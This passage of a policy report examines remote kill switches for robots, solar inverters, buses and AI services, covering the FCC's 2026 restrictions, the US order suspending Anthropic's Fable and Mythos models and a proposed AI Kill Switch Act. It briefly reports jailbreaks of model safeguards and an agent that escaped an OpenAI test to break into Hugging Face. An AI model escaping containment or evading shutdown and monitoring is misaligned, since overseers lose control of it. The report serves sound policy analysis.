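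### A robot that runs on another company's model

Embodied could release its own code but not OpenAI's model. An escrow agent would have the same problem, because a maker can deposit only what it has the right to give away. That leaves the robot's body, the software that moves it, the instructions that gave it its character, and perhaps its memories of the household.

Connecting the robot to another model can restore its speech but may change its behaviour. Embodied advertised a filter that steered children away from unsafe topics, and a parent who changes the model would need to check that the robot still does this. The father's robot might be less amusing with a new model, but the far more serious risk is that it might misinterpret which pills he wants, so someone should test it again before he relies on it.

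A maker can lose the AI model its device relies on even when its own business is healthy, because the supplier may raise its prices, retire the model or have to obey a government order. SB 898 would have let the maker shorten its support period if the supplier withdrew a service and the maker couldn't reasonably replace it. That exception would seldom apply to a language model, because several companies sell them and others can be downloaded. It might apply to a model that controls movement, since a model trained for one robot's joints and hands won't automatically work with another's.

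The maker's contract with the supplier could reduce this risk by letting a fixed copy of the model stay on the robot. Under American bankruptcy law, if the supplier goes bankrupt and abandons the software licence, the maker can generally keep using the software it already has, but it can't make the supplier keep running a server. A maker with a licensed copy on each robot could therefore keep the robots talking, while one that had bought only online access would have to find another model.

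## Remote switches in the hands of foreign makers or hackers

A stolen signing key can do more harm than one that disappears with a failed company. The security argument against remote disabling has four premises:

1. The maker can send one command to every unit of a product.
2. Every unit obeys a command that carries the right key.
3. A thief, a new owner or a government can take the key or force the maker to use it.
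4. Stopping or controlling every unit at once does far more harm than the same number of scattered breakdowns.

If all four premises are true, an enemy could stop safe robots with the same switch that lets a maker stop dangerous ones in an afternoon. The evidence comes mostly from buses, solar equipment and small robots, and is stronger for some premises than for others.

### Can the maker reach every unit?

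In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, drove two electric buses into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports Ruter's findings that the VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over a network, but that Yutong could reach each of its buses through a Romanian SIM card to update software and diagnose faults. This access extended to the system that manages the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable.

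Ruter didn't report stopping a bus this way. Fortune (2025) made the stronger claim that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the bus's internet unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval.

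Yutong's denial doesn't fully address Ruter's finding, which concerned the battery and power supply. A bus without power can't run, even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. The two companies could settle the question by watching together as someone tries to stop a bus remotely.

The news prompted inquiries in Britain and Denmark, and heise online's *Investigation* reports that the access could affect 850 buses made by the Chinese company Yutong. Sustainable Bus points out that a new Mercedes model has remote updates too, so the premise holds for many modern products, wherever their makers are based.

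### Does an attacker need the key?

Flaws in Unitree's robots suggest that an attacker may not need the maker's key. In April 2025 two researchers reported that the company's Go1 robot dog came with hidden remote access, which let outsiders watch through its cameras and control it. About 1,900 robots were exposed, including some at MIT and Princeton, according to The Body Problem's *Designed In*, an essay on connected robots.

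That September, another team found a flaw in newer Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker could take over one robot and use it to infect others nearby. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) mentions the resulting fear of a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots controlled by one attacker. Such an attack could spread through a building without a fleet-wide command.

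The G1 also raises privacy concerns even when nobody is attacking it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) summarises research that found the G1 regularly sent battery and movement data, and sometimes sound recordings, to remote servers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) concludes that a humanoid could both leak data and serve as a base for attacks on other systems. The 2026 survey also cites an experiment in which researchers bypassed the safety limits of another Unitree robot's language model every time, so it would be unwise to count on a robot's AI to refuse a harmful command.

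Other makers have had similar problems. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally gained access to the cameras and maps of about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums and reported the problem, according to FindLaw. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, Australia's ABC News reported.

Protecting the signing key is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a maker could keep its key secure and still sell robots that strangers can control.

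### Who could take or compel the keyholder?

Control over consumer devices can pass to a foreign company through a legal takeover. The American company iRobot, which has sold more than 50 million devices, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, took it over. People who chose an American brand of vacuum now depend on a company in another country for updates.

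Governments can also put pressure on whoever controls a remote switch. The Body Problem cites Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. In a May 2025 Reuters article carried by TechCentral, experts said this could give Beijing control over Chinese-made solar inverters abroad. Neither source gives an example of China ordering a company to disable consumer products, so this use of the law remains a prediction. The concern is not limited to China, since other governments have emergency powers over AI companies.

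A keyholder may also misuse a switch for its own reasons. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use. On November 15, 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries and displayed a message that they weren't allowed there. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* links the shutdown to a commercial dispute. The American company Sol-Ark reportedly had exclusive rights to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, but other dealers had been selling Deye-branded ones.

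Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company said that "a few inverters" had shown a warning because they automatically check whether they are authorised. It called the check a safety measure, since the units lacked American certification. Utility Dive's statement that inverters "were disabled from China" goes further than the evidence. As with the iLife vacuum, it isn't clear whether a person sent a command.

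Even if Deye's account is accurate, it doesn't excuse the company, because somebody there decided which inverters would fail the check. BornCity reports that units without an internet connection kept working, which suggests the check relied on Deye's servers. If so, anyone who could change the list of authorised units could disable an inverter without sending it a command.

Nobody seems to have established how many inverters stopped. In a comment on BornCity's article, one owner described 16 days without power or running water at a property in Costa Rica before Deye supplied a code. Sol-Ark offered affected Americans replacements at a reduced price, so they had to pay twice for a working inverter. The case is the clearest evidence that a maker's remote control over its products can leave households without something they need, although it didn't involve a hacker or a hostile government.

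### How much worse is a stop that hits everyone?

Inverters show the danger of a simultaneous stop most clearly because they share an electricity grid. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which has an interest in keeping out Chinese competition, estimated that Chinese-made inverters handled more than 200 gigawatts. If both figures are right, an attacker could cause such disruption by controlling less than 2% of that capacity.

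Home robots don't share a grid, and there are still too few of them for a shutdown to threaten a country. But a shutdown could overwhelm the people who have to replace them. Suppose 100,000 households depend on care robots, and each robot is out of order for two days a year. On an average day, about 550 households need a human carer at short notice. After a fleet-wide shutdown, all 100,000 need one on the same day, about 180 times as many. An agency that could easily help the father after an ordinary breakdown might be unable to help him then.

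An attacker who could move the robots would be more dangerous than one who could only shut them down. A robot that stops working can't do much harm to a household that has other help, but a hijacked one could hit someone. The security argument therefore applies to software updates as well as the off switch, because a channel that can deliver new movement software can deliver an improvement, a shutdown or an attack.

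| Case | Access that someone demonstrated or reported | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yutong buses | The maker could reach the battery and power system | None |
| Deye inverters | Inverters stopped after failing an authorisation check | Owners lost power during a sales dispute, though Deye denies remote control |
| Unitree robots | Outsiders could watch, take control and spread an infection | No confirmed attack on owners |
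| DJI vacuums | One engineer reached about 7,000 homes | None by him |
| Ecovacs vacuums | Outsiders could take control | Hackers abused several owners |

### The FCC's decision on foreign-made robots

The American government responded on July 28, 2026, by restricting sales. The FCC maintains a Covered List of communications equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, it can add a product only on a finding by Congress or by qualified security officials. A group convened by the White House sent findings on robots and inverters on July 27, and the FCC added both to the list the next day.

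The FCC (2026) notice quotes the group's fear that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates lists the evidence behind the finding, including the flaws in Unitree's robots and access to thousands of home robots. Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, notes that the FCC named no confirmed campaign against robots in use. The decision rests mainly on evidence that robots were accessed, rather than evidence that they were misused.

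The FCC's rule on foreign-made robots covers much more than humanoids. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves on the ground, can work at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any dock. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation, data collection or remote commands. Many robot vacuums and lawnmowers qualify, but connected cars, drones, fixed industrial arms and certain medical and mobility devices don't. A care robot that regulators classed as a mobility aid might therefore be exempt, even if its maker could stop it remotely.

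"Foreign-produced" refers to where a robot is built, not who owns the company. A robot generally counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Morgan Lewis adds that the component test generally doesn't apply to off-the-shelf products, so some consumer robots may only need to be built in the United States to qualify.

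A maker can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which exempts a robot or a class of robots. The application must describe the company's owners, parts and software suppliers, and include a timetable for making the product in the United States. Thirteen robot makers had exemptions by October 31, according to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026). Only one of them, the American company Matic, makes vacuums. The large Chinese brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs had no exemption.

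The decision blocks only new models, so a family that already owns a Unitree robot can keep using it but still depends on the same maker and servers.

The FCC's waiver lets such robots keep receiving security patches until at least 2029. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that they would be more open to attack without the waiver. The waiver seems right, since known flaws are a more immediate danger than a hypothetical order from Beijing. But if it lapses in 2029, the robots may still be online with flaws that nobody is allowed to fix.

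### Security or protectionism?

Supporters think the rule came just in time. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as embedded in American life as foreign telecoms equipment had. It also openly welcomes the rule as industrial policy. *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Robert Little, a robotics adviser, on why banning a few companies wouldn't be enough. He thinks the administration believes the risk comes from the Chinese government's authority over every company in the country.

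An American court can punish a domestic maker that abuses its remote switch, but it can do very little to a company in Hangzhou that follows an order from its own government. This is the best argument for a rule based on where the maker is located. Patching every known security flaw wouldn't remove the risk of such an order.

The ban isn't well aimed at foreign control of signing keys, though. An American company that builds its robots in Canada or Japan is covered even if it keeps its signing key in California, while a Chinese company that manufactures in the United States may avoid the ban and still keep its key in China. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* predicts that officials will reject most applications that rely heavily on Chinese suppliers. That would narrow the second gap for companies that need approval, but a robot that already counts as domestic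 doesn't need it.

Critics see this as protectionism. *Trump's Sloppy, Incompetent Chinese Protectionism Expanded To Robot Vacuums, Lawnmowers* (Bode, 2026) quotes The Verge's complaint that the government asks applicants no security questions, "not one". Gizmodo's *Trump's Robot Vacuum Ban Sucks for Everyone* similarly objects that the rule concentrates on manufacturing. The Verge slightly overstates its case, because the application asks where the firmware comes from and who is responsible for updates. Those answers help identify who can control the device remotely. But they don't show whether a hacker can break in, and K&L Gates thinks the process is more about commitments to manufacture in America than a technical audit.

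A domestic maker's switch raises many of the same problems. *The Body Problem* describes a hypothetical reputable American company that sends an update to 300 warehouse robots. The company has tested the new AI model carefully, but it can't predict every change in the robots' behavior, and the warehouse has no practical way to check. Nobody in the example is malicious, but one company can still change what all the robots do. In a similar real case, an automatic update from Deye left some of its small inverters unable to feed in electricity, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, and it reached owners who had tried to block it.

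The government's treatment of inverters shows how far national security can diverge from consumer protection. On August 20 the FCC (2026) limited the inverter part of the list to inverters that work alongside the public grid. The Department of War had reasoned that the risk from other inverters is "limited to local impacts". Those impacts would presumably include sixteen days without power or water at one property, or a father stuck in his chair.

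### Making a remote switch harder to abuse

Designers could keep the remote stop and make it harder to misuse, but the simplest option is to leave it out. After the Deye shutdowns, the rival inverter companies EG4 Electronics (2024) and Luxpowertek promised not to use "unauthorized software or codes to disable hardware" sold through their channels. The promise was good advertising, but the word "unauthorized" still allows a lock that the companies themselves authorise. They also promised free software updates, which could contain such a lock. A technical guarantee would require a robot that accepts no remote updates, or accepts them only when its owner agrees.

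Leaving out the remote switch makes it harder to take dangerous products out of use. In early November 2016, customers still had about 15% of the phones Samsung had recalled in the United States. If owners kept the same share of 100,000 recalled robots, 15,000 dangerous machines would stay in use.

Splitting the key makes it harder for one party to act alone. The maker, an independent laboratory and a consumer organisation could each hold a share, with any two needed for a command. If an attacker has a 5% chance per year of gaining control of any one holder, and the three chances are independent, the chance of controlling at least two is about 0.7%. Needing two holders shouldn't delay emergency commands much. If each holder answers an emergency call within an hour 90% of the time, at least two will do so about 97% of the time. Requiring all three would lower that to 73%. The chances of losing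 control of each holder are no longer independent if one government can compel several of them, so they should probably be in different countries.

A shutdown command that expires limits how long a wrongful shutdown lasts. A robot might return to use after 24 hours unless the keyholders renewed the stop. Expiry doesn't delay the original command, but a defective robot could start moving again if a renewal doesn't reach it. For a serious defect, it would be safer to keep only the dangerous function locked and let the household use the others.

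Rate limits prevent a remote switch from turning off every robot at once. With a limit of 1,000 robots an hour, an attack that the maker notices after three hours would reach 3,000 of 100,000 robots. The robots would have to enforce the limit themselves, for example by each waiting a random time before obeying, because an attacker who had broken into the maker's servers could remove a limit set there.

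The same limit would spread a genuine safety stop over 100 hours, so the average robot would wait about two days. If a defect gives each robot a one in 1,000 chance per year of injuring someone, the delay would cause about 0.6 injuries across the fleet. If the chance is one in 1,000 per day, the delay would cause about 200. A fixed limit is reasonable for ordinary defects but dangerous for severe ones. One solution is to let the three keyholders override the limit if they all agree.

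Signed public logs make secret commands much harder. The maker would publish a record of each command, and a robot would reject any command without a matching record. The process should take only minutes. Outsiders could see, for example, that a company had disabled 40 robots in one city and ask why. However, the log wouldn't prevent the shutdown, and a detailed entry might reveal a flaw to attackers before every robot had the patch. The public record of a command to a single home should leave out the address.

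| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Delay when a defect is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote disabling | Any shutdown from a distance | Days or weeks, until owners act | Some owners never do |
| Split keys | One thief or company acting alone | About an hour | One government may control several holders |
| Expiring commands | Long wrongful shutdowns | None at first | A dangerous robot may restart |
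| Rate limits | Stopping every home at once | Up to about four days in the example | Far too slow for a severe defect |
| Signed public logs | Secret commands | Minutes | Misuse becomes visible but can still happen |

These protections have to cover software updates as well as shutdown commands. Otherwise, someone with the update key could install firmware that ignores them all.

Ruter chose a different protection, which doesn't rely on the maker. The critical systems in its Yutong buses have only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can cut that connection or hold back an update until its staff have inspected it. A family can't inspect robot software, but an independent laboratory could do so for thousands of families. Inspection would delay urgent patches, so the laboratory would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

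None of this would have closed the hidden access on Unitree's Go1, which didn't depend on an official shutdown command. Finding that kind of flaw takes outside researchers who are allowed to take the robot apart, even if the next model is built in America.

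## Government orders to shut down AI services

A government doesn't need a signing key or access to the maker's servers to stop a product. If the product depends on an AI model in a data centre, officials can order the company that runs the model to stop providing it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

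Every product built on either model lost access to it that evening, although nobody sent a command to any device. The FCC's decision blocks new models of foreign-made robots, and the drunk-driving law would let a car stop itself, but neither lets officials end a service that people already use.

### A letter on a Friday evening

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

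The order was in writing, but early accounts of it were confusing because the government didn't publish it and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg News later saw a copy, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without the public consultation a general rule would need.

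Lutnick's letter required a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could use either model. It applied until further notice and threatened civil and criminal penalties. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been the best people to fix the flaw.

Mayer Brown lists two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

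Both were new uses of the law. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still considered the legal framework plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter's legal grounds were public.

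### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

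Anthropic said the technique was narrow and the results were minor. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that researchers at Amazon wrote the report and that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including older ones and one from OpenAI that was already public.

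Both sides therefore accept that someone got around the safeguards. They disagree about whether this gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic has the better evidence, because it named the models that could do the same thing, while the letter gave no details. Rozenshtein also mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its models back, and it did change Fable. Its new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

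On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but another company couldn't use that description to test its own model.

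Rozenshtein's main criticism was that no standard or process governed the decision. He called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality conflicts, and argued that Congress should write proper rules if Washington wants to switch models on and off. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans raised similar concerns in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking Lutnick what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

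### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to shut those systems down.

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through an online service or something similar. The company is covered only if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

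That last test has a loophole if it applies to each model separately. Fable went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The bill would therefore not have covered Anthropic during Fable's first months, when surprises are most likely. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models would close the loophole. The Department of Homeland Security could settle this itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

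The secretary can give an order only after a "covered incident". Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as one, as does an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The last type is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

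If a robot killed the father, the incident would fall far short of the ten-death threshold, but loss of control requires no minimum harm. Its definition includes disobeying the operator in a "high-stakes context", so a model that ignored the robot maker's instructions while the robot was lifting someone might qualify even if nobody got hurt.

The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it may not cover the incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that in July an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Officials could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agent got out, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

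The bill wouldn't have authorised the June order on Fable either, because tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack is misuse by a person, not the model pursuing a goal of its own. But the bill leaves the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so Lutnick could still send another letter.

### From the order to an appeal

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. They would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days. When the department writes the detailed rules, it would have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing the system or disabling one capability to a full shutdown, but it wouldn't have to require them. The measures include moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

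An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing one. The bill then sets a timetable.

| Stage | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | As soon as practicable | The company carries out the order, preserves the model and its records, and notifies operators and users where it can |
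| Petition | 48 hours after the order | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Reply | Five days after the petition | The secretary answers, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Court review | 60 days after the order | The company may go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Fines | Each day of a violation | Up to $2 million, or up to $20 million for violating the emergency provisions |

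The department must also check that the company has complied and report the order to Congress. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from its covered models. That fine could apply to a company that failed to notify users, because the duty to notify them is among the emergency provisions.

Users would learn about the order and how it might affect them, but only the company could petition the secretary or use the bill's route to court. The father might know exactly why his robot no longer understood him but have no right to ask for the model back. He would have to hope that the company challenged the order. The company would often want the same thing as its customers, but it might prefer to stay on good terms with the department or move everyone to a newer model.

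He could try an ordinary lawsuit against the government. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued over the June order on June 23, claiming a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned eight days later. A similar lawsuit would be harder under the bill, because courts sometimes decide that when a law gives one group a right of appeal, no one else can sue. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that consumers couldn't challenge federal milk-pricing orders, partly because Congress had given the right to challenge them to the companies that handle milk.

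The bill sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't specify what a company must do to get it lifted. The second omission is surprising because Lieu had signed the June letter asking Lutnick for his criteria for restoring access.

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. His chances may be better in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and their party will control both chambers. But President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic bills (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). In September the Senate blocked a rival bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of an AI shutoff but didn't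 require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation, new safety regulations*, 2026).

### Would a robot maker fall under the bill?

Suppose the maker of the father's robot rents a covered language model from an AI company. The robot incorporates the model, and the maker arguably offers it to customers as an online service, so the answer depends on whether the maker earns $500 million from the model.

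If the full price of every robot counts, the maker would reach $500 million by selling 25,000 robots at $20,000 each. If it only rents them at $499 a month, it would need about 83,500 subscribers for a full year. If only the model's share of the price counts, say $20 a month, it would need more than 2 million robots. Makers worldwide shipped little more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that makes only home robots would almost certainly fall below the threshold for now. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget also thought the threshold was too high to catch "the everyday deployer". But a robot maker in the same corporate group as a large AI company might be covered, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue.

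A company that sold thousands of robots to households could also claim an exemption. The bill doesn't cover a company that offers the technology only for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization". Lieu and Moran probably had hobbyists and researchers in mind, but 1X's terms already limit its Neo robot to personal, domestic use.

None of this would protect the father, because the AI supplier would be covered and an order to the supplier would also affect his robot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the June order's restrictions could also extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that companies had built on the models. A robot maker that relied on Fable would have had to find a replacement on a Friday evening.

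The robot's response would depend partly on what it was doing at the time. Between chores, it would fall back on its on-board skills. In the middle of a chore, the outcome would depend on how the maker had divided the work between the robot and the cloud model. For example, if the model sends the steps for heating soup one at a time and stops after the robot has turned on the hob, the robot may leave the pan boiling while it waits for the next step.

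The maker could prevent this by having the cloud model send the whole plan at the start, or by storing a safe ending for each step on the robot, such as turning off the hob or lowering the father back into his chair. The on-board AI would carry out that ending as soon as the robot lost contact with the model. An ordinary internet outage would cause the same problem, so a well-designed robot should have this protection anyway.

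A backup model would shorten the disruption. The June order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so a maker that had already tested an older one could have switched to it that night. Without that preparation, testing might take weeks. If the family hired a carer at $90 a day for the 19 days Fable was unavailable, they would spend $1,710. Neither the June letter nor the bill provides compensation. The bill's most useful measure for people who depend on a robot is therefore the move to a backup or earlier version, and it would be better if the department had to require it.

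### Why models on the device are largely out of reach

An order to an AI supplier works because the model runs on computers the supplier controls. If a copy runs on the robot's own chips, the robot would keep going even if the supplier shut down all its data centres. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible interventions at many levels, from hardware to networks and software, and notes that whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the technology's developer or owner. In the father's flat, the household controls the battery and the Wi-Fi, the robot maker controls the firmware, and the developer of an on-board model may control nothing.

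The bill would let officials order a robot maker to send a firmware lock only if the maker was a covered company. The lock wouldn't reach a robot that its owner kept offline in local mode. If a robot did receive the lock, the harm would probably be greater than from losing a cloud model, because on-board AI usually controls walking and grasping.

The definitions also fit on-board models badly. A model small enough for a battery-powered robot usually costs far less than $100 million to train. Its developer may have trained it to imitate a much larger model, and the bill doesn't specify whether the larger model's computing counts. A developer that only publishes a model for download may not be providing it through an online service "or other similar mechanism."

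*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes him on the danger from "advanced closed-weight models", which seem to concern him most. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the model, private. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy, and an order to the developer can't recall those copies.

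Shutting down an AI service doesn't stop a robot that runs its model on board. This helps a household that wants to keep using its robot, but it hinders officials who need to stop a dangerous one. Without an internet connection, such a robot can't attack a bank or a power grid. It can still hurt people nearby, but stopping it locally is faster than getting a federal order.

### What a shutdown power could prevent

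The main argument for letting officials shut down a model is that its owner may wait too long. A company loses money as soon as it turns off a popular model, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the model stays on. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic declined a chance to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The June order also gives supporters a practical argument. Officials have shown that they will use whatever law they can find to shut down a model, so a statute with deadlines, court review and a report to Congress might restrain them more than the present arrangement. The sponsors mentioned the order when they announced their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

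Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, thinks the debate is misdirected. Giella quotes him as saying AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him. OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), and a switch is no use until someone knows there is something to stop. Still, monitoring wouldn't help if a company saw the danger and kept its model running.

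### What could go wrong with the power

Anthropic's history with the government shows why companies fear political misuse. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. In the company's lawsuit over those actions, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind them "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth then celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out the company.

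This doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment. But a company in a dispute with the administration would have good reason to worry that the bill would let an order take effect before any court had seen the evidence. An order would require a covered incident, which gives the company some protection, but the secretary decides whether one has occurred.

Attackers might also abuse the switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the mandate would make critical infrastructure less secure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device that gave American officials a way to read private messages. The government dropped it after wide opposition and the discovery of a flaw. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because under the bill officials would tell a company to turn off servers it can already turn off, and would hold no key themselves.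 A forged order seems a more realistic danger. Disobeying a real one could cost $20 million a day, so staff might comply first and check later. The department and the companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on how to confirm an order.

A shutdown also hurts everyone who was using the model safely. If 100 million people rely on a model and losing it costs each of them $1 a day, a full shutdown would cost $100 million on the first day, which is the bill's threshold for a damaging incident. It might still be worthwhile if the incident would otherwise get much worse. But if blocking one account or one dangerous ability would stop the incident, that would cost far less. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive step that will work.

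In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier warn that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who would use the switch but much vaguer about the other two points, since an order could affect anything from one account to an entire model, and "loss of control" could cover both a catastrophe and a minor act of disobedience.

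### Britain's refusal

By early September 2026, members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

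The UK government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was available or being developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the decision to reject a kill switch understandable. He thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and infrastructure operators, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

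This argument is convincing for an AI system that attacks British computers from a data centre abroad, because its operator might ignore a British order, but it is less convincing for consumer products. If a faulty model made home robots dangerous, cutting off the service to British homes would protect the people in them even if the same robots kept working in France.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). But Britain can lose those models without passing a law, as it did in June when a decision in Washington cut its users off from Fable. A British kill switch couldn't have restored their access.

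### How ordinary recalls differ

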